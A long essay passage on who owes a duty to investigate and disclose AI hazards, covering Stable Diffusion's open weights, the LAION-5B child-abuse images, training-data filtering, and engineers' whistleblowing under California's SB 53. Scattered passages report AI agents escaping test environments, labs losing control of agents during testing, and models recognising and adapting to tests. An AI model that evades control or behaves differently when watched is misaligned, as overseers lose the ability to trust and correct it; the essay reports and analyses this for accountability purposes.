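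The strongest reason to treat the release of weights as close to creation is that nobody can undo it. The German maker of leather sprays could ask shops to return the cans. Runway took version 1.5 off Hugging Face in August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked why it was still available. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Another user then posted a copy on the site, labelled as a mirror of the deleted page. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wants people to stop distributing such models. That would make them harder to find but would not remove them from the computers of people who already have them. Within two months of the first release, Stability claimed more than 200,000 downloads.

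The release also ends most of the developer's control over how people use the model. Getty dropped one of its claims because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the offending pictures, presumably on services it ran itself. A developer cannot block prompts when people run the model on their own computers, and those users can also switch off a filter that checks finished images.

A published paper can't be recalled either, so permanence does not fully explain the difference. The amount of work left to do also matters. Someone who had read the latent diffusion paper still had to gather many images, get access to a large cluster and decide to train a model, whereas someone who had the weights needed only a home computer with a fairly good graphics card. Whoever trained a model from the paper could also examine it and keep it private. As Hart and Honoré would point out, a user who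 misuses the model does so freely and deliberately, but this misuse is the danger that makes releasing the weights risky, much as burglars make it risky to leave a door open.

A developer can do little after it publishes a model, so it has to do most of its investigating beforehand. When Mel learned about the brakes, he could call Fielding, but Runway could not call everyone who had its model, let alone the people whose faces those users might put into pictures. It could publish a warning and stop distributing the weights, and it should have done both as soon as it had reason to think the model was producing images of child abuse.

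CompVis therefore owed a creator's duty for the versions it released, and Runway owed one for version 1.5. Runway's case is fairly clear, since one of its employees had helped to lead the original work. Besides providing computing power, Stability joined in discussions about the training, publicised the release and itself served the model to the public through DreamStudio. It therefore owed the duty for DreamStudio and probably some of it for the rest.

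Hugging Face helped expose people to the model by distributing it, though it had not trained it. A host like this can't study every upload, but it ought to act when it learns that one is harmful. Acting may still achieve little. 404 Media found that users had copied models of real people to Hugging Face from Civitai, a site used mainly for pornography, some using a program that uploaded the models in batches. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about how it would moderate them.

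### Open weights in 2026

The leading open-weight models of 2026 include general language models that can write and run programs, so losing control of one could matter much more than losing control of an image generator. Anthropic switched off some safeguards for its tests with Irregular, but it could switch them on again for the public. With open weights, each user decides whether to use the safeguards, and some will leave them off.

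Open models are still somewhat behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The delay gives hospitals time to repair their networks if someone warns them. But a model that is a year out of date can still be used to attack a hospital that hasn't made those repairs.

The first developer whose model escapes from a test may honestly say that it did not expect this. A developer that publishes a model of similar ability some months later, after several firms have described their escapes, no longer has that excuse. It should test for escapes before release, both with the safeguards in place and with them removed, since some users will remove them, and publish the results, including the bad ones.

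### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines, a text-to-image model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Freshfields explains that a company that develops a model and puts it on the market is the provider even if it uses someone else's repository. Hosting a model therefore would not by itself make Hugging Face its provider.

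Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers are exempt from this if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers of those models must also assess and reduce the risks, whether or not they publish the weights.

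This arrangement is roughly right for frontier models, because publishing a dangerous model is a poor substitute for assessing the danger. It works less well for hazards like Stable Diffusion's, because how easily a model produces sexual images of real people depends much more on its training data than on the number of operations used to train it.

The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as a provider, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Slaughter and May notes that a modifier who can't know or estimate the original figure may use a fixed threshold instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations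 for a model with systemic risk. The 50,000 chips in the earlier cloud example would perform that many operations in about two days.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the modifier's obligations cover only the modification. This fits the view that a contributor may owe a creator's duty for part of a hazard. If someone retrains an open model to be better at breaking into networks, they should investigate what they have added, and the original developer remains responsible for the rest.

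A small change can still create a large hazard. Teaching an image model to draw one particular woman presumably takes a tiny fraction of the original computing, far less than a third. But the person who does it has tailored the model to her and knows exactly what it is for, so he is clearly a creator on the five questions, whatever his status under the Act. The fraction is a convenient way to identify companies that have in effect trained a new model, but a bad way to decide who made a hazard.

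Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out almost three years before the Commission's guidelines, but it would have been hard to classify under them. If Runway were a separate company modifying someone else's work, its 595,000 extra steps would have exceeded the one-third threshold unless the training behind version 1.2 had amounted to about 1.8 million similar steps. But that threshold applies only to downstream companies, and if Runway was one of the original makers, the extra training was just a further stage in the same model's lifecycle. Freshfields says that when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is typically whoever coordinates them, and CompVis, Runway and Stability would have had trouble agreeing on who that was.

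### Whether openness is disclosure

Defenders of open weights can argue that they have already served the purpose of the creator's duty. A closed developer asks the public to trust its account of its own model and may say nothing, as Google did about Gemini until a newspaper asked. Anyone can test an open model without the developer's permission. Stable Diffusion supports this argument to some extent. Its makers named their training data, and because the index was public, outsiders could search it and find links to images of child abuse. A company that kept its data and model private might never have allowed that search.

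A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and one can't read its dangers from them. Finding those dangers requires running the model many times and knowing what to try. In Getty's case, the two sides' technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion sometimes put a version of Getty's watermark on its pictures, and on the probable cause. They also agreed that it was hard to determine precisely how likely the watermark was to appear, because there were so many possible prompts and each would need many images. If it is hard to measure how often a model reproduces a familiar logo, it is probably at least as hard to discover an ability that nobody has thought of.

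The Stanford report came out in December 2023, more than a year after Runway published version 1.5. During that year, people who wanted to abuse the model had the same access as people who wanted to examine it, and probably more motivation. Its potential victims could also have downloaded it, but they learned nothing from having that option.

Developers can also publish a model's weights while disclosing less about its training. The documentation for Stable Diffusion's first two generations mentioned the adult content in the training data. For the larger XL models of 2023, Stability no longer documented how it had trained them or mentioned such content, although it published the weights of several.

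A developer who publishes a model's weights deserves some credit for making it easier for others to investigate. But a creator's duty requires the developer to investigate too and tell people what it finds, because volunteers may never do that work or may finish it after the harm has begun.

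## Data suppliers: LAION-5B and biological training data

The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on pictures listed in LAION-5B, an index that a nonprofit called LAION had compiled from other people's websites and published in 2022. Most of the people who made the pictures had presumably never heard of the index. Other data suppliers know much more about how their work will be used, because a training firm pays them to write material for a particular model.

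### How LAION built the index

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the *LAION-5B* dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the address and caption of each captioned image, downloaded the images, and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption fitted its image. They discarded the poor fits, about 90% of some 50 billion images. LAION published links and captions for the remaining 5.85 billion images but not the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them had to download them from the web.

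LAION also used CLIP to try to filter out illegal images. It kept images that were offensive but legal, and published a score for how likely each image was to be pornographic so that developers could decide what to leave out. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the index only for academic research and warned against using it for products without careful checks. But they also cited Stable Diffusion as evidence that the index was useful, and named Stability AI and Hugging Face as sponsors. LAION therefore had good reason to expect that the data would end up in a popular product.

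### The Stanford investigation

In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began looking for images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. The AI researcher Alex Champandard had tipped him off after finding an entry whose caption seemed to describe such an image. American law bars most researchers from viewing these images, so *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on hashes, digital fingerprints that identify a picture without anyone having to look at it.

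Thiel took links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, confirmed matches where it could. He then searched the index for entries that closely resembled the confirmed ones. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), he found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. His report called this a significant undercount, partly because the lists of known images are incomplete and many of the links no longer worked.

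LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's official publication date, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford. The complaint seems fair, since with earlier notice from Stanford, LAION could have withdrawn the index before people learned from the news what was in it. But Stanford had reported the images' addresses to child-protection bodies, which could try to get the images themselves taken down.

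In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had compared fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children. Researchers now must state their affiliation to get access, and they can choose a stricter version without most of the pornography.

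If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone with the old index could have found them by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But matching fingerprints can't find a picture that nobody has reported, so the figure is an upper bound only for images that the child-protection bodies already knew about in July 2024.

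### What LAION could have known in 2022

LAION had public warning of explicit content in its data before it released LAION-5B. In *Multimodal datasets* (October 2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, and found that innocent searches returned pornography and images of rape. They also tested the labels LAION used to flag explicit content. Of 34,516 entries with "Desi", a word for South Asians, in the caption, about 34% had a sexual term in the caption or web address. LAION's labels rated 79% of those as unlikely to be explicit. The list of sexual terms included "hot", so some of these entries were probably harmless, but the result gave LAION good reason to distrust its filters. Schuhmann and colleagues cited the audit and said they had improved the labels in response.

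LAION also knew that illegal images might have got through. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat in 2021 that LAION had tried to remove them but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

LAION had to download every picture to score its caption, so it could have computed fingerprints then and asked a child-protection body to compare them with its lists of known abuse images. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION could have used a method similar to his before publishing. By March 2023, nine months before Thiel's report, LAION had computed fingerprints for the whole index to stop anyone from slipping false images into it, and it needed only the lists to run the check. It used the same fingerprints to clean the index in 2024, and the Canadian centre's list alone produced 1,129 matches.

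Thiel told Fortune (2023) he had the impression that AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures had built the original dataset. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but it was also a reason to consult people with that experience. LAION says that a small nonprofit can't clean up the whole internet, and nobody could reasonably ask it to. But it could have checked the part it republished, or published a smaller index if it couldn't afford to check so many images.

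LAION was also slow to act on a report from a user. In August 2022 the user told Hugging Face, which offered the index for download, about an entry that seemed to concern child abuse. One of the index's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

How much these images affected Stable Diffusion is uncertain. Thiel's report said that they probably had some influence, and that repeated copies of one picture might reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. But a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two even if its training data contains no images of abuse. A case study by the child-safety group Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), lists both the illegal images and this combination among the reasons for version 1.5's unusually high risk. Separating the two influences would require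 retraining the same model without the illegal images.

### An experiment with biological data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did an experiment of this kind with text related to biological threats. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on all the text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They then repeated a little of the remaining text so that both models had the same amount of training.

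O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with harmless questions that require knowledge close to what a biological attack might involve. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still knew or guessed some answers. The filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

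The filtered models also regained little of the missing knowledge when trained further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail after much less further training.

This experiment comes close to applying the but-for test directly. The models had the same design and differed only in their training data, so O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the missing knowledge to the documents left out. Experimenters can rarely do this with other inputs. Without chips there would be no model to examine, and with a rival's chips the model would probably have much the same abilities. Researchers can't test an investor's effect this way either, because they can't rerun the company's history without that investor.

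But the experiment measured the combined effect of the removed documents, so it can't be used to work out what any one supplier contributed. If ten journals had published the same fact, removing one journal's articles would probably have changed nothing, just as the training run could have done without any one of its 100 engineers. The filter was also deliberately broad, so it must have removed a lot of harmless biology along with the material that mattered.

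O'Brien and colleagues used models far smaller than frontier models, and tested only what the models knew, not whether they could help someone carry out a task. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data, but training one both with and without the filtering to find out would be extremely expensive. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information if a person or a search tool gave it the relevant passage.

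The result may not apply to other kinds of hazard either. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, removing a few thousand illegal images from LAION-5B might have done little to stop Stable Diffusion from producing new ones. Leaving those images in would still be wrong, because every download harms the children pictured.

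### Evo 2 and proposals to grade biological data

Developers can also leave data out without first measuring what it contributes. Evo 2, released in 2025, is a model that learns from DNA sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. This also made it less useful to vaccine researchers. Because the developers published the weights, other people can train the model further on the excluded genomes.

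The developers made this choice themselves, since the databases that hold such genomes supply them to all kinds of researchers. In 2025 and 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed involving the suppliers through a system that would grade biological data by risk, much as biosafety levels do for laboratories. Most data would stay open, and controls would apply to the small part most likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

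Grades would let a database's managers pass on a warning with their data, even though they can't predict what every model will learn from it. However, somebody has to assign the grade before knowing how much the data contributes. Experiments like O'Brien and colleagues' could provide some evidence, but grading can do little about data that thousands of people have already copied.

### Which data suppliers owe a creator's duty

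People whose work or images were used without their knowledge owe no creator's duty. Many of them could count as causes of the model under the NESS test, including the abused children pictured in LAION-5B, but it would be grotesque to ask those children to investigate the model. Even people who discover that their work is in a dataset may be unable to get it removed. In 2023 a German photographer asked LAION to exclude his pictures. According to 404 Media, LAION billed him $979, saying his copyright claim was unjustified.

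A scientist who publishes dangerous findings about a virus is in a different position, because she chose to make them public. She should consider who might misuse them before she publishes, but she would owe that to the public even if no AI model were ever trained on her paper. Like researchers who publish a method, she doesn't have to investigate the models that use her work.

Curators, who select and assemble data, have a creator's duty for the data they release. LAION chose the source, designed the filters and published the result for people to train models on. It could have found and removed the illegal images, and Stability AI could not have used the index if LAION hadn't published it. LAION therefore had a duty to investigate the index, but not every model trained on it. Hopkins and colleagues also count platform owners, such as social media sites, among data providers. A platform that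 sells its users' posts for training has the same duty as LAION and is better able to fulfil it, because it holds the original posts and receives users' complaints about them.

A curator should tell training firms where the data came from, what it checked for and how often those checks fail. LAION published much of this. It should also have told firms plainly that it had not compared the images with lists of known abuse images, and warned them as soon as it learned of a problem. A public notice was necessary because LAION didn't know everyone who had downloaded the index, but it could also have written directly to Stability AI.

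A firm that trains a model on a dataset has its own duty to inspect the data, even if the curator has issued a warning. Google trained its first Imagen research model partly on LAION-400M. The model's developers audited the dataset, found pornography and racist slurs, and judged it unfit for public use. Google says it never released that model.

Curators sometimes have to be careful about what they disclose. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents their filter had removed. Those documents came from public data, but gathering them into one collection would have made them easier to misuse.

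Paid vendors who build material for a particular model come closest to being creators of its hazards. Suppose a firm pays a vendor to have biologists write difficult laboratory problems, with worked solutions, for its next model. The vendor knows what the material is for and has tailored it to a particular ability. The vendor may also be hard to replace, since expert material is expensive. The project that produced the test questions used by O'Brien and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. If the model learns something dangerous from the problems, the vendor helped make that hazard and owes a creator's duty for it. A vendor who supplied examples of polite emails would owe no such duty for the model's knowledge of biology.

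The firm ordered the problems and already knows their general purpose, so the vendor should tell it what it may not know, such as which solutions contain hazardous details that nobody asked for, who checked them, and whether other firms have bought similar material. The vendor can't test the finished model, but it can ask what the firm found in its tests before writing more problems. If the firm won't answer and the vendor has good reason to think the model is dangerous, the vendor should stop supplying the material and tell a regulator, and a confidentiality agreement is no better an excuse for not doing so than it would be for an investor.

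The vendor also needs information from the firm, because the same problems may add a great deal to a model trained on little material about viruses and almost nothing to one whose training data already covered the subject fully. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several frontier developers had said they filtered harmful content out of their training data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it had checked that the filtering worked.

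## Individual engineers: employees of OpenAI and Anthropic

Many engineers at the firm that trains a model can check for themselves what it learned, and some of them run the tests, while a data vendor has to ask the firm. This puts the engineers closer to a hazard than almost any other contributor, but people who work close to a danger don't always think that dealing with it is their job.

### How engineers see their own part

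For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people on four continents who build AI systems. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. All but one were men. The interviewees generally agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was somebody else's job.

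Participants saw different people as responsible, depending on their own position. One man who worked on general tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment for a customer whose pipes become gun barrels. He didn't know how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built demonstration translation systems thought the client that put such a system into service had final responsibility. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was much closer to the users, but program managers dealt with them, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Another participant said nobody above him had given him time to think about responsible AI.

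Widder and Nafus put much of the problem down to modularity rather than reading these remarks as attempts to dodge blame. Modularity means dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. This is a sensible way to write software, but a programmer who is used to ignoring other people's code may also come to ignore the people the software affects. The same engineers were more aware of these effects outside work. One found it hard to answer when acquaintances asked whether his job was getting people killed by drones.

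These 27 interviews can't show how common such views are, and most of the participants were not building frontier models. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can't easily say that the next company in the chain will deal with the danger, since her own employer decides what to train and release, but she can say that the next team will. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes shared responsibility among the conditions that make accountability impossible, because responsibility split across several roles, teams or levels of management may be so diluted that no one person has to answer for the harm.

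*Excuses, excuses* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2025) argues that it is morally unjustifiable for the market to treat developers as marginal in moral decisions when they are central to the business of AI. The paper compares what developers said in earlier studies with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum associated with the problem of many hands. It finds that developers regard themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a community that would examine their choices.

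Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she agrees that legal responsibility should rest with chief executives or the companies that deploy a system, while developers should have to account for the choices they made. The distinction is useful because an engineer may owe people an explanation or a warning without owing them damages. Having written only part of a system is a poor reason for an engineer to refuse to explain that part, especially if she knew what it was for.

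### The letters of 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share it. Employees could have warned the public, but "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report something illegal, and many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

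The letter asked companies to accept four principles. The first was to stop using agreements that forbid employees to criticise the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with a "vested economic benefit". AI firms pay people partly in shares, so a firm that could interfere with shares an employee had already earned could put strong pressure on her even after she left. The letter doesn't quote the agreements, so it doesn't show exactly what they prohibited.

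Under the other principles, companies would provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and would support a culture of open criticism while protecting trade secrets. They would also not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should start with the anonymous process if an adequate one existed.

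Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. The group is very small, but this pattern fits the letter's claim that people feared retaliation.

Signing the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, seems to have been much less frightening. That evening it had 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints it in full and repeats a rough estimate that 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed.

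The letter warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that their capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of that work. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the signatories disagreed about whether to. Leo Gao of OpenAI said companies must coordinate to slow a "deadly race", while his colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping.

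Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, complained that the letter's wording was too soft. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of tests, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right, since a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. Both have a point, but a warning is less useful to the people in danger if they can't tell what it is about.

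Neither letter told the public about a particular hazard. The first asked companies to let employees do that, and the second asked a government to prepare for a general danger. In the hospital example, an engineer who signed both letters would still not have told the hospitals anything about the model.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, signed the 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reproduces the first post, in which he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He also wrote that people developing AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the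 end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had worked there for four months and still held equity in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

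His interviews were more qualified than his posts. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. So his complaint was mainly about the race between companies. He also said that models now recognise when somebody is testing them and take this into account in their answers, which he called routine in his work.

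Supporters and critics both called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say to one another, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Some critics suspected a coordinated campaign for regulations that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

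His account of himself seems fair. He told the public what many insiders believe. That is valuable, but it is closer to a warning from someone who knows about the hazards than to an engineer's report on something she built.

### A small causal share and a close view

An engineer's causal share of a model can be tiny. In the run with 100 engineers, each scored 1/41. But an engineer may have watched the model leave its test environment, while a director who voted to release it had read only a summary. If the duty to disclose depended on causal share, the engineer would have almost no duty, even though she knew the most. But the director could reduce his duty by not reading the summary if it depended on knowledge alone.

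The puzzle is less troubling if one separates whether someone has a creator's duty from what that duty requires. What she contributed and what she could have known about it help to settle whether she has the duty, but what it requires depends mostly on what she can see and do now. The engineer can report what she saw, and the director can order an investigation and delay the release. Each partly depends on the other, since a director may know nothing because the engineers thought hazards were another team's business, and the engineers may have thought so because no director ever asked them about hazards.

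An engineer's small share of the work also doesn't make her warning less useful. If she has evidence that the model can enter hospital networks, the hospitals need it just as much whether she has 59 colleagues or 99. Her colleagues' silence wouldn't excuse hers, just as the leather-spray directors couldn't excuse their own votes by pointing to one another's.

Engineers' duties still vary greatly with their jobs. A junior engineer who replaces faulty processors during a training run does general work that plenty of people could do, and she rarely sees what the model can do. She has a creator's duty for her own mistakes, such as leaving a test network open, but otherwise only a knower's duty to report a hazard she happens to notice.

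The engineer who wrote the exercises from which the model learned to break into networks is in a very different position, because she designed them for that purpose and knew it. She ought to find out what the model learned from them and make sure that whoever decides on the release has seen the results. If the firm won't test the model or won't show her the results, that refusal is itself worth reporting. If her manager told her to write the exercises, the manager shares her duty, but she still has it.

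A leader who can halt the training run has nearly the same duty as the firm itself. One company can slow down alone, although competition makes it hard, as the 2026 letter said. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own training. A chief executive who signs the letter can also delay his own company's next model, whereas signing may be most of what a junior engineer can do about the pace of AI development.

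### From the employer to a regulator or the public

An engineer who finds a hazard should normally tell her employer first. The firm can repeat her test in case she is wrong, and it can repair or withhold the model. But she owes the warning to the people in danger, so telling the firm is enough only if the firm acts on it.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the exercises reports that the model can enter hospital networks. If her manager agrees to delay the release and have the hospitals warned, she only needs to check later that both happened. If he says the release date is fixed, she should go to the board, and then to a regulator if the board does nothing. She could reasonably go straight to the regulator if the people who would receive her report were hiding the danger, or if the release was only hours away.

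Honest disagreement is harder to deal with. The testers in the hospital example believed a faulty configuration explained the model's escapes. An engineer who disagreed, and failed to persuade colleagues who had examined the evidence carefully, might be mistaken. If employees took every lost argument to the newspapers, firms would show test results to fewer of them, and more hazards would go unnoticed. A regulator is a better audience for such a dispute because it can question both sides and keep the details secret.

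If the regulator can't or won't act and people could use the information to protect themselves, she should make it public. Even then, she should leave out whatever would mainly help attackers. For example, she should tell hospitals which weaknesses to repair without releasing the exercises.

Employees may not feel free to do any of this. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state also said OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. These are allegations, but if the figure is right, some OpenAI employees presumably knew about escapes the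 public had never heard of.

### What SB 53 protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given some of these employees additional legal protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general law already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to the authorities or a superior. SB 53 created new violations that employees can report, such as a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. It also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") when they report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken.

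A covered employee may report such a risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. According to the text published by FindLaw, the developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports. This partly addresses the 2024 letter's complaint about confidentiality agreements.

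Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Any officer or director the employee accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive them, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Employers must remind all employees of their rights in writing each year, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes. These rules should make it harder for directors to claim ignorance and for engineers to claim that nobody would listen.

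The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. The model in the hospital example needed very little human help, but if criminals chose the targets and gave the orders, an engineer who warned the attorney general might have no protection unless she could also point to a violation of the law.

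It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The phrase might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. The engineer who wrote the break-in exercises might therefore not be covered, although she may understand the danger best.

SB 53 does not protect contractors unless a court treats them as employees. The California Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. This gap is unfortunate because AI companies often use contractors to test their models. An engineer at Irregular who discovered that a client was hiding a dangerous result would have no protection under SB 53.

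The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent. The authorities may also be able to do little with a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make the companies change their behaviour. An engineer could therefore make every report the law protects, see nothing happen, and have to choose between staying silent and speaking publicly at her own risk.

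California can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a bigger deterrent. She can claim damages, ask for a court order against the company, and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

### The cost of speaking and the effect of resigning

According to Griffin, developers who become whistleblowers often give up any future career, along with a lot of money and prestige. It can seem unfair to ask this of one engineer among hundreds when the firm could publish the same facts without anyone losing a job.

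An engineer can sometimes disclose a danger without losing her career. It is fair to expect any engineer to use an anonymous internal channel, although LawAI warns that companies can probably identify some of the people who use it. Going to a regulator is riskier, and going public is riskier still. How much risk an engineer should accept depends on how serious the danger is and how much she helped to create it. The engineer who wrote the break-in exercises should be prepared to lose her job to prevent attacks on hospitals. One who only heard about the model's abilities over lunch would deserve admiration for accepting the same risk, but it would be harsh to blame her if she stopped after telling her manager and the regulator.

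An engineer's responsibility for staying silent also depends on her circumstances. Someone with valuable shares and several job offers can speak up at less risk than someone who must leave the country if she loses her job. The firm controls much of that risk. If it threatens employees who speak up, it may give them an excuse for staying silent, but it becomes more responsible for their silence.

Some engineers find quieter ways to avoid doing harm. One of Widder and Nafus's participants had watched videos of garment workers whose movements a client wanted software to track. They worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and she worried the software would count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest. Griffin similarly describes developers who claim that an unethical request isn't technically feasible. These tactics may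 keep one team from contributing, but they warn nobody, and the client can hire another team.

Resigning has the same limitation. It ends an engineer's contribution to future models, but does nothing about a model she has already helped to make. If the engineer who wrote the exercises resigned without telling anyone what the model could do, the hospitals would be in the same danger as before. She would also lose access to the test results, and the firm would lose somebody who might have objected to the release.

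A resignation can make a warning more effective, however. Coxon would probably have had a smaller audience if he had kept his job, and it is harder to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's shares because he left without any. He also spoke publicly, and since he says he saw no particular failure at Anthropic, a general warning may have been all he could give. But his responsibility for the models he worked on didn't end when he left. If he realised next year that something in his pretraining research had made one of them dangerous, he should tell the company that has the model, and a regulator if the company did nothing.

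## Whether the duty should rest on one firm or be shared

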